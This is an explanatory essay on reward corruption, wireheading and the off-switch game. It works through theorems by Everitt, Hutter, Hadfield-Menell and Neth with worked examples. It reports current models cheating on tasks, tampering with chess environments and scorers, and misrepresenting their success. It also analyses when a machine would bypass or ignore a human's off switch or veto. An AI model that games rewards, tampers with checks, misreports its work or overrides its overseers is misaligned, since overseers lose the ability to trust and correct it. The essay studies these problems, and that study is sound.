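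An accurate model of the world does not determine whose wishes count. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, treats "corrupting the reward generator" as a separate problem. If an agent's utility depends on what people value, it can raise its utility by changing the people, even if every sensor works perfectly. Hibbard proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so a designer must choose which time's values to use.

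### Two worlds with the same readings

Everitt and colleagues' corrupt-reward process adds a corruption function C to an ordinary decision process, so each state has a true reward and an observed one. The agent need not cause the corruption. The definition covers a short circuit in the shower, a bug in the scoring program, and a hijacked signal. It also covers a real case they cite, in which a program learning a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

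They prove their theorem, that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible when nothing limits the true rewards or the corruption, by pairing each world with a mirror image. Write $\dot R$ for the true reward. The mirror world has

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x).$$

The observed reward in the mirror world is $C_s(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))) = C_s(\dot R(s))$, the same as in the original. Any policy therefore receives the same observations with the same probabilities in both worlds, and acts the same way.

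Suppose a policy collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, and so t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can collect in the original world. The most that any policy can collect in the mirror world is then t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the worst policy's regret in the original world, choosing the original world where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

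Suppose the cleaning robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.6 when the robot bakes. If the readings are right, the shower is better by 0.4 per step. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 0.4 for baking, so baking is better by 0.4 per step.

| Policy | Loss per step if the readings are right | Loss per step in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|
| Always shower | 0 | 0.4 |
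| Always bake | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shower half the time | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A robot that showers a fraction p of the time loses 0.4(1 − p) per step in one world and 0.4p in the other. The two losses add up to 0.4, so every policy loses at least 0.2 per step in one of the worlds. Learning cannot help, because the robot's observations are the same in both. A robot that decides by tossing a fair coin loses 0.2 per step in each world, so no policy has a better worst case.

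The proof depends on the mirror world being possible, and that world is bizarre because it inverts nearly every reading. Ruling it out defeats the proof but leaves much of the problem. Suppose that at most one of the two readings is wrong. The shower might be worth 0 and baking 0.6, or the shower might be worth 1 and baking 0. The robot minimizes its worst-case loss by showering 62.5% of the time, which loses 0.375 a step in either world. With no limit on corruption, the true rewards could be 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, and the smallest worst-case loss is 0.5 a step. Knowing that at least one sensor works, without knowing which, reduces that loss by only 0.125 a step.

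### Limited corruption and Bayesian agents

Everitt and colleagues' main assumption is that reward readings are correct in certain safe states, such as the designers' laboratory, and corrupt in at most q of the remaining "risky" states. They considered assuming instead that no reading is far from the truth, but rejected this because it fails in all their examples, where a reading is high and the true reward is close to zero.

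They then make the agent's task easier, so that any failure is more significant. The agent can reach any state and stay there. There are also plenty of good states, since at least half of the risky ones have a true reward of 1/2 or more, and a similar condition holds at every other reward level.

One agent in this task maximises observed reward. The other is a Bayesian agent that treats each reading only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects, given its beliefs about which sensors may be faulty. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in some classes of worlds that meet all these conditions, both agents can lose 1 − 1/n reward per step in the long run, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

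Suppose that the sensors in ten rooms read 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and that at most two are faulty. The Bayesian robot visits every room and settles in the one it then thinks best, say the one reading 1. The readings would be the same in a world where this room is really worth 0.1 and the room reading 0.1 is really worth 1. The assumption allows this world because only two sensors are wrong in it. There, the robot gets 0.9 less per step than it would in the best room, forever. If the robot settles in a different room, the same construction gives a world where that room is the worst.

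More visits don't help, because the only evidence about a room's reward is the sensor reading inside that room. The robot's choice therefore depends on its prior beliefs about faults. If those beliefs are accurate, it does as well on average as any agent could, so the theorem is no argument against a Bayesian robot whose designers know which sensors tend to fail. But it does show that treating rewards as evidence is not a safeguard when the designers lack that knowledge.

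The agent that maximises readings fails even in easy cases. Everitt and colleagues simulated a small grid in which one tile had a reading of 1 but was worth 0, and another had a correct reading of 0.9. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, had averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward below 0.01. A quantilizer, an agent that picks at random among the states with high readings, did better.

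### Judging a state from somewhere else

The ten-room problem is hard because each sensor can be checked only against itself. Everitt and colleagues therefore study "decoupled" feedback, where an agent in one state can receive a report about the reward in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask its owner how much reward it should get for standing in the shower.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for every state, it can get reports from a safe state or from more than 2q states. When there are more than 2q reports, the proof uses a majority vote. At most q reports are wrong, so more than q are right, and the right ones all agree. Under these conditions, the Bayesian agent that failed before has an average regret that goes to zero.

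Suppose that at most one room in the flat garbles reports, so q = 1, and that the robot can get a report on the shower's value while in the hall, the kitchen or the bathroom. The bathroom report gives 1 and the other two give 0. Three reports are more than 2q = 2, so the robot can conclude that the shower is worth 0.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if no reward reading is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues think an agent could meet it by learning from stories, which describe many situations and are available in many places, or from a person's careful evaluations in a safe laboratory. Learning by watching a person act is a borderline case, because each action gives information only about nearby states.

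The vote works because the theorem assumes that whether a report is faulty depends on where the robot receives it, not on what the report is about. This assumption fits a wet sensor, but not an owner who wrongly believes that bleach is good for carpets and says so in every room. The robot would then get the same wrong answer everywhere, and more rooms would only make it more confident.

The theorem also assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in, can reach every state, and cannot change the corruption function through its actions. Everitt and colleagues list the last point as an open question, using the example of an agent that builds itself a delusion box. One could try to include the box by counting "kitchen, box on" and "kitchen, box off" as separate states. The three rooms then make six states, and readings are corrupt in the three with the box on. A majority vote now needs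 reports from more than six states, but there are only six. A safe state can still provide the guarantee, but only if the designers know of a situation in which the box is certainly off and the robot can return to it.

### The no-wireheading theorem

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, design an agent that has no incentive to tamper. The agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s. A person with an unknown utility function u values the outcome at u(s). The sensor may distort this number, and the agent observes a reward r. The agent starts with two sets of beliefs:

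- B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing r there. These predictions take any tampering into account.
- C(u) is the probability that the person's utility function is u. It implies a separate forecast of the reward, C(r | s), which is the total probability of the utility functions that value s at r. This forecast takes a working sensor for granted.

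Once it sees r, the agent updates C by Bayes' rule and judges the state by what it now believes the person wants. To value an action, it averages this judgement over the states and rewards that it expects:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s\mid a)\sum_{u} u(s)\sum_{r} B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

This is not enough to prevent tampering, as an example with the numbers from Everitt and Hutter's chess-playing agent shows. The cleaning robot is considering bleaching the hall carpet. It thinks the owner would probably hate this (utility −1, probability 2/3) but might love it (utility 1, probability 1/3). Leaving the carpet alone is worth 0 either way. The robot can also bleach the carpet and fix its sensor at 1. Only an owner who loves bleached carpets would give a reward of 1, so once the robot sees that reading, it will be certain that its owner loves them. It therefore values this plan at 1 and adopts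 it. Everitt and Hutter prove that V(a) always equals the expected observed reward, so this agent tampers whenever an ordinary reward maximiser would.

They therefore restrict the agent to actions that keep the two forecasts equal. An action is "consistency preserving" if, in every state that it might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r.$$

Fixing the sensor breaks this rule, because B then assigns probability 1 to a reading of 1, while C assigns it 1/3. Bleaching with an honest sensor obeys the rule, since both forecasts are 1/3.

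The proof that this works is short. Write [u(s) = r] for 1 if u values s at r, and 0 otherwise. For a permitted action, C(r | s) can replace B(r | s), and it then cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule:

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r) = \sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{C(r\mid s)} = C(u).$$

Putting this into the formula for V(a) gives

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The observed reward has dropped out of the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by raising it. Bleaching the carpet is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the robot leaves it alone. The robot can still learn from rewards, because its beliefs have to stay the same only on average across possible readings, and any actual reading may change them. Everitt and Hutter also ran a simulation with 20 states. A reward maximiser always chose a state whose sensor was stuck at the highest reading, while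 under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with accurate sensors.

The theorem is attractive because designers never have to list which actions count as tampering, though they must meet several other conditions.

### What the theorem rests on

The two forecasts must agree wherever the sensor works. Suppose that B gives a 40% chance of a reward of 1 after honest bleaching, while C gives 1/3. The rule then forbids an honest action, and it might permit a distorted sensor that gives a reward of 1 a third of the time. The rule could also forbid every action, so Everitt and Hutter assume separately that at least one passes.

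Designers can adjust C to match B using a few states where they know the sensor works. In the simulation, which had ten possible utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. Designers could instead build B from C, but then they would have to specify how every state distorts the signal. If they could do that, they could tell the agent to maximise the undistorted reward directly and would not need the theorem.

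A small mismatch does limited harm in a single step. V(a) equals the expected observed reward, so if a rule tolerates an error of 0.01 in the probability of each of the rewards 1 and −1, the agent can gain at most 0.02 by exploiting it. Everitt and Hutter leave open how sensitive their results are to such approximations.

Even exact agreement does not guarantee an accurate sensor. If the robot considers its owner equally likely to love or hate bleached carpets, a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 leaves both forecasts at one half, so it passes. The robot then reads its owner's dislike as approval. Everitt and Hutter list this swap as permitted in their chess example, but the odds there are two to one, so their definition rules it out if the agent predicts the swapped readings correctly. Their simulation usually excluded such swaps because the odds were uneven.

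The model also has only one step, so the rule checks the sensor only in the next state. The robot might leave the bathroom door open, and the sensor would still work for one more move while steam drifts towards it. On the following move, every action may lead to a state with a faulty sensor, and the rule may forbid them all. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work. They explain why they avoided a simpler design that just maximises the final formula at each step using its current beliefs about the owner. That agent's goal would change whenever it learned something, so it would have a reason to avoid learning.

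Finally, Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor goes wrong only if the agent deliberately tampers with it. They consider this natural because tampering usually takes effort, but they acknowledge that the theorem does not rule out accidents or interference by other people. The formula for V(a) still holds after an accident, but the agent may draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants.

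Over several steps, one accident could undo the protection. Suppose the bathroom is really worth 0.2, but water shorts the sensor on the robot's first visit, causing a reading of 1. The robot discards every utility function that values the bathroom at less than 1. From then on, C predicts a reading of 1 there, and so does B if the sensor stays broken. The two forecasts agree, so the rule permits further visits, and the robot stays in the bathroom.

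An appendix to the paper adds a condition on the utility functions the agent considers. One candidate might be "the owner wants the sensor to read high". A broken sensor gives no evidence against this function, because the function makes the reading itself the goal. If the robot became convinced of it, locking the sensor at 1 would satisfy the rule and be the best possible action. The proof would still hold, but u would again depend on the reading. Designers can exclude such functions or give them very little weight. If the remaining functions depend on the sensor only slightly, the incentive to tamper is correspondingly small.

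### Cheating and tampering in current systems

The agents in these theorems maximise a signal while they act. Developers typically use rewards to train a language model and then deploy it without them, so Ring and Orseau's inequality does not directly predict what a deployed model will do. Testers measure how often a model passes a task without doing it properly. It can do this by cheating on the task without touching the scoring, for example by looking up the answer, or by altering the scorer or the record that the scorer reads. The second is closer to the delusion box. Most published rates combine the two.

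The widest range comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) and *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) report further results.

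| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures cover more than tampering. According to Faisal, the test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one counted case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using.

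Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 runs of security tasks by 22 models. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. Stricter instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on security tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

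Rates in ordinary use appear to be lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

The clearest evidence of altering the signal comes from a chess experiment by Palisade Research, a safety organisation. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the figures from the experiment's August 2025 version. The researchers told models to win against a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the game's environment in 88% of its runs, and won only that way. OpenAI's earlier o1-preview attempted to do so in 36% of 123 runs. Editing the stored position changes the record that decides the game, so the result no longer shows who played better. But the models could not beat the engine honestly, so in Ring and Orseau's terms $\bar r$ was 0, which is where tampering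 is most attractive. These rates are therefore weak evidence about tasks that a model can complete.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* used an AI classifier to label 3,607 unverified reports by users of AI agents. It labelled 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking and, separately, 45 (1.2%) as test tampering. These are shares of posted complaints, so they don't show how often agents do either.

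Measuring cheating raises the same problem as measuring reward. Testers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot it, but both can be unreliable, as Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Efroni instead builds known loopholes into the tasks, so that a program can detect when a model uses one.

InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Penalising a model for the shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning may teach it to hide them instead of avoiding them.

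## Human overseers who decide correctly: the off-switch game

Everitt and Hutter's agent treats each reward as evidence of what its owner wants, and a person who switches a machine off gives the same kind of evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that a machine will leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what a person wants and the person always decides correctly. The theorem addresses the old worry that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. As Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Earlier work by Nate Soares and others had at best made a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

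### The game

The machine is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the human compared with doing nothing, and U may be negative. The human can't write down everything she cares about, so the machine doesn't know U and has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Its sole aim is to get her the highest payoff. It has three moves:

| Machine's move | Payoff if the human allows the action | Payoff if she switches the machine off |
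|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the human | U | U |
| Defer: propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Disabling the off switch is one way to act at once. The human's decision changes the payoff only when the machine defers.

Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U to her, and E for an average over the machine's beliefs about U. Deferring is then worth E[π(U)U], and the machine's incentive to defer is the difference between that and its best alternative:

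$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}.$$

If Δ is positive, the machine defers.

The machine can gain by deferring only if π(U) changes with U. If the human allows the action with the same probability p whatever it is worth, deferring is worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. The machine then gains nothing by waiting for her decision, just as it would gain nothing by waiting to see whether lightning strikes it. In the cleaning robot's model, only a label made the variable H a human's choice. Here, the mathematics can distinguish a human from lightning because her decision carries information about U.

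### Theorem 1 and the step that needs a perfect human

Theorem 1 states that if the human always decides correctly, Δ is never negative. If the machine also gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, Δ is greater than zero, so deferring is the only best move. The proof is short:

1. Deferring is worth E[π(U)U].
2. A human who decides correctly allows the action when U is 0 or more and switches the machine off when U is negative. So π(U) is 1 in the one case and 0 in the other.
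3. It follows that π(U)U is always equal to the larger of U and 0.
4. The larger of U and 0 is never less than U and never less than 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off.

The same reasoning gives the size of the incentive:

$$\Delta = \min\{E[\max(-U,0)],\;E[\max(U,0)]\}.$$

Deferring beats acting at once by E[max(−U, 0)], the expected harm that the human's vetoes prevent, and beats switching off by E[max(U, 0)], the expected benefit of the actions she allows. The incentive to defer is the smaller of these two amounts, because the machine compares deferring with its best alternative.

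Step 2 assumes a perfect human. The theorem does state this premise, as "rational policy", but the phrase covers several requirements. The human has to know what the action is worth to her, choose accordingly, and press the button she meant to press, and the machine has to receive her choice unaltered. She may not know what the action is worth to her simply because the machine has information she lacks.

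Step 3 holds for each value of U, not just on average. With a perfect human, deferring yields at least as much utility as the alternatives whatever the value of U, so a machine that defers serves her well even if its beliefs about her are badly wrong. This is a large part of the theorem's appeal, but it no longer holds once the human makes mistakes.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example Russell uses to illustrate the theorem. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking at once because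 her vetoes prevent an average loss of 20 in 40% of cases.

A more confident assistant still has a reason to ask, though a weaker one. If it thinks the booking is worth something from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the assistant is certain of U, Δ is exactly 0 if the human decides correctly, and negative if there is any chance that she decides wrongly.

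### A human who sometimes errs

Suppose that an action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 1 = 8. Deferring to a perfect human is worth 9. Now suppose that the human decides wrongly with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)\times 10 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 10 \;=\; 9 - 10\,\varepsilon.$$

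This is less than 8 once ε exceeds 10%, the machine's own estimate of the chance that its proposal is wrong. When mistakes in either direction are equally bad, the machine leaves the decision to itself or the human, whichever is less likely to be wrong.

A machine that stops deferring is not always misbehaving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be nearly sure that it should keep driving safely, while the toddler is unlikely to notice a fault or respond sensibly to it. They think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

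### Theorem 2: a noisily rational human

Real people err more often in some cases than in others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" human, who usually gets important decisions right and is less reliable about unimportant ones:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

β measures how unreliable she is. If β is 10, she allows an action worth 30 about 95% of the time and an action worth −30 about 5% of the time, but an action worth 1 only 52% of the time. As β approaches 0, she becomes a perfect judge, and as it grows without limit, her chance of allowing any action approaches 50%.

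Theorem 2 also assumes that the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

- σ² is the machine's uncertainty about what the action is worth.
- π′(U) is the slope of π, meaning how much more likely the human is to allow the action for each extra unit it is worth to her. Its average, E[π′(U)], is a rough measure of how well her decisions track her interests. For the noisily rational human it equals E[π(U)(1 − π(U))]/β.
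- |μ| is the size of the machine's best estimate of U, ignoring the sign.
- C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. If μ is positive, the machine would have acted, so C means that she switches it off. If μ is negative, C means that she lets it go ahead.

If her overrulings were independent of U, the machine would expect to lose |μ| Pr(C). Because they depend on U, it also expects to gain σ² E[π′(U)].

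The proof uses a standard identity for a normally distributed X, E[X f(X)] = μE[f(X)] + σ²E[f′(X)]. With f = π and X = U, deferring is worth μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. The machine's best alternative is worth μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise. Subtracting this from the value of deferring leaves σ²E[π′(U)] plus a second term, which is −μ(1 − E[π(U)]) if μ is positive and μE[π(U)] otherwise. In both cases the second term equals −|μ| Pr(C).

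The next table compares two machines that face the same human, with β equal to 10. Both expect the action to be worth 10 to her, but one is more uncertain.

| | σ = 10 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is harmful | 16% | 31% |
| Gain from the human's judgement | 1.78 | 5.62 |
| Loss from her overrulings, if random | 3.03 | 3.52 |
| Incentive to defer (Δ) | −1.25 | 2.10 |
| Δ if she never erred | 0.83 | 3.96 |

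The more uncertain machine defers to her, and the other bypasses her. The toddler in the car is an extreme case of the left-hand column, with very small σ and very large β. A machine whose best estimate is exactly 0 defers however large β is, because it expects to gain nothing by acting on its own judgement. If the average slope is negative, meaning that the human tends to veto the better actions, deferring isn't worthwhile however uncertain the machine is.

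### The cost of making a machine more uncertain

Theorem 2 seems to suggest that designers can get more deference by making the machine less sure of itself, but this can lower the average payoff. Suppose the evidence warrants σ = 10, but the designers program the machine to believe that σ = 20. It now defers, and the average payoff is 10 − 1.25 = 8.75 instead of the 10 it would have been if the machine had acted at once.

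Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this loss for a designer who sells machines to customers with varying preferences. Each machine gets one noisy estimate of what its customer wants. Customers did best, on average, when the machine's uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule would give. More uncertainty than that strengthened the machine's incentive to defer but made it less valuable, and this loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from. They conclude that overconfidence makes a machine hard to correct, while too little confidence makes it ineffective.

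### Other beliefs and other patterns of error

Normal distributions and the noisily rational formula make Theorem 2 easy to prove, but neither is a natural assumption. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) set out to avoid both in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. Because the human has only two options, when she picks the wrong one she does exactly what a perfectly rational person with the opposite preferences would do. So they replace the erring human with a rational player who has the true utility function with some probability, and its negative the rest of the time. Ordinary game theory, which assumes rational players, then applies. When this player has the reversed preferences, she and the machine are playing a zero-sum game.

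They conclude that the machine's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Acting at once beats deferring if

$$P(\text{good})\times P(\text{wrong veto})\times\text{average gain} \;>\; P(\text{bad})\times P(\text{right veto})\times\text{average loss}.$$

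In other words, the machine bypasses the human when it expects her to block more value than she saves.

Suppose the assistant thinks the hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60, and that Alice wrongly rejects 20% of the bookings she would like and wrongly approves 10% of those she would dislike. Her wrong rejections lose 0.6 × 0.2 × 30 = 3.6 on average, and her correct ones save 0.4 × 0.9 × 20 = 7.2. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking is worth 10 + 7.2 − 3.6 = 13.6, so the assistant should ask.

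Wängberg and colleagues present the result as valid for any belief and any pattern of human error, but the proof tacitly assumes that Alice's chance of error doesn't depend on how good the action is. Only then is it correct to multiply the chance that she allows a good action by the average value of all good actions, as the proof does. Suppose instead that the good hotels are worth either 2 or 58 to her, equally often, and that she wrongly rejects 40% of the 2s and none of the 58s. She still rejects 20% of good hotels, and their average value is still 30, so the formula gives an expected loss of 3.6 from her wrong vetoes. The actual expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.24.

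A noisily rational human also errs mostly when little is at stake, so the five numbers understate the value of deferring to her. They overstate it for someone who panics when the stakes are high. Using the average value of the actions the human allows would fix the formula, but the machine would then need to know which mistakes she makes as well as how often.

### What deferring has to do with learning

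Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem with an older one on the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent has several possible actions f and can either choose one now or first learn the answer to a question. If p(k) is the probability of answer k, then

$$\sum_k p(k)\,\max_f E[f\mid k] \;\ge\; \max_f E[f].$$

The left side is the value of learning the answer and then choosing the best action, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the agent could ignore the answer and take the action that looks best now, which would be worth the right side on average. Choosing the best action after each answer can't be worse, so free information never makes such an agent expect to do worse.

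Neth examines what this reasoning requires when a machine asks a human for permission. The machine must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly on the answer, and the answer must reflect what the human prefers. Good's theorem also requires that asking have no side effects, but a proposal might change Alice's preferences. Neth sets that problem aside but worries that an assistant could have an incentive to make her easier to please, much as Hibbard's agent could raise its utility by changing people.

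Neth's premises have different consequences for two kinds of off switch. One kind cuts the power, so a machine that defers to the human has to obey. The other only sends a message, and the machine decides what to do after receiving it. In the original game, both kinds lead to the same result, because a machine told "no" by a human who always decides correctly has no reason to go ahead.

### A machine that does not maximise expected utility

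Some decision theorists, such as Lara Buchak, think a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. Neth reports that agents that follow Buchak's risk-weighted theory sometimes refuse free information because they give extra weight to the risk that it will mislead them.

This can happen in the example with payoffs of 10 and −10 if the machine starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the square of its probability. The action has a 90% chance of being good, so acting at once is worth −10 + 20 × 0.9² = 6.2 to the machine. If the human errs 12% of the time, a "no" lowers that chance to 55%. Acting would then be worth −10 + 20 × 0.55², or about −3.9, so the machine would switch itself off. After a "yes" it would act. Before it asks, it has a 98.8% chance of avoiding the harm and a 79.2% chance of gaining 10, which makes asking worth −10 + 10 × 0.988²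 + 10 × 0.792² ≈ 6.03. That is less than 6.2, so the machine prefers to act without asking. A machine that maximised expected utility would act whatever the human said, so it would lose nothing by asking.

But risk aversion can also make a machine more willing to defer. If the switch cuts the power, this risk-averse machine keeps deferring until the human's error rate reaches about 11%, compared with 10% for the machine that maximises expected utility.

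Neth's other example is a machine that has a range of probabilities instead of a single one and, like the infra-Bayesian agents, values each option by its worst case. Suppose the machine knows only that the human's error rate is between 0 and 30%. In the worst case, deferring is worth 9 − 3 = 6, so it acts without asking, which is worth 8. A machine that maximises expected utility and thinks the error rate averages 5% values deferring at 8.5, so it defers. Neth accepts that designers could avoid unusual decision rules, but points out that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want their machines to be as well.

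These machines bypass a human who makes mistakes. If the human always decides correctly, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U, so a machine with either decision rule has no reason to bypass her. The accuracy of the human's signal therefore matters much more than the choice of decision rule.

### A machine that may update incorrectly

Neth has two reasons to doubt that a machine can be certain of updating correctly. The first is computational: in 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact updating is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and the dependencies between them. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do exact updating in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists approximate updating as NP-hard too.

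This argument still holds after a recent result in complexity theory. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm is faster than exponential but far slower than polynomial. Cooper's proof did not use the hypothesis, so exact updating is still NP-hard, and whether P equals NP is still unsettled.

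A sharper result has lost its support. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved that no algorithm can update arbitrary networks of high "treewidth", roughly those with densely tangled connections, in polynomial time. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which they noted is stronger than P ≠ NP. Their conclusion may still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Fortnow says of such results in general.

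The refutation makes no difference on any computer that could be built. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large. The algorithm also doesn't help with some other hard problems, such as the travelling salesperson problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

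The computational argument has a different weakness, which is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Networks of low treewidth can be updated in time proportional to their size, and the assistant can update on Alice's "no" in one line of arithmetic. An assistant with a large, highly interconnected model of Alice's life would have to approximate, but the hardness results don't show that it would get this particular update wrong.

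Neth's second reason seems stronger. A machine is a physical system whose updating can go wrong in many ways, and an advanced machine will probably know this. Neth has shown elsewhere that an agent that gives any probability to updating incorrectly will, in some situations, rationally refuse free information. This is why the cleaning robot that expected to pick the worse room one time in ten declined to check the bathroom. A switch that cuts the power avoids this problem because it works without the machine having to interpret anything.

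### A signal that may mislead

The premise about accurate signals matters for both kinds of switch. Neth returns to the confident assistant, which thinks the hotel is worth something from −10 to 90. With some small probability ε, the answer it receives is the opposite of what Alice really prefers. Asking and obeying is then worth

$$0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\,\varepsilon.$$

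Booking at once is worth 40, so the assistant stops asking when ε is greater than 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The threshold is low because Alice's vetoes add only half a point even when she makes no errors, and each wrong veto loses a booking worth 45 on average.

Neth points out that similar examples exist for any error rate above zero, if the assistant is confident enough. The limit is easy to calculate for different beliefs about the hotel's value:

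| Range of values the assistant considers | Chance that Alice would dislike the hotel | Value of booking at once | Value of asking, if signals are accurate | Error rate at which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Engineers might fix a noisy line that turns "yes" into "no". People who lie about what they want, or who deceive themselves, are harder to deal with. Neth adds that people may also mislead for strategic reasons. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that the human in the game has no incentive to lie to the machine. This rules out strategic lying if the game accurately describes their relationship, but it doesn't address noise or self-deception.

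Designers might try to build a machine that assigns no probability to misleading answers. Neth doubts that every training method would allow this. Such a machine would also be bad at anything that requires an accurate model of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and Neth thinks people would be unlikely to deploy it for important work. A false model of the human can also make a machine stop deferring.

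### Hearing "no" and going ahead

In Neth's example the assistant satisfies every condition of Good's theorem, so it never expects to lose by learning Alice's answer. It still refuses to defer, because deferring also removes its option to book the hotel if she says no.

Suppose ε is 2%. Asking and obeying is then worth 40.5 − 0.82 = 39.68, less than the 40 from booking at once. If the switch only sends a message, the assistant can ask and then decide for itself. By Bayes' rule, a "no" means there is an 84% chance that Alice actually dislikes the hotel and a 16% chance that she likes it. Booking would lose her 5 on average if she dislikes it and gain her 45 if she likes it, so it is still worth about 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5 ≈ 2.8. The assistant therefore books after either answer, and asking first is worth exactly 40, the same as booking at once.

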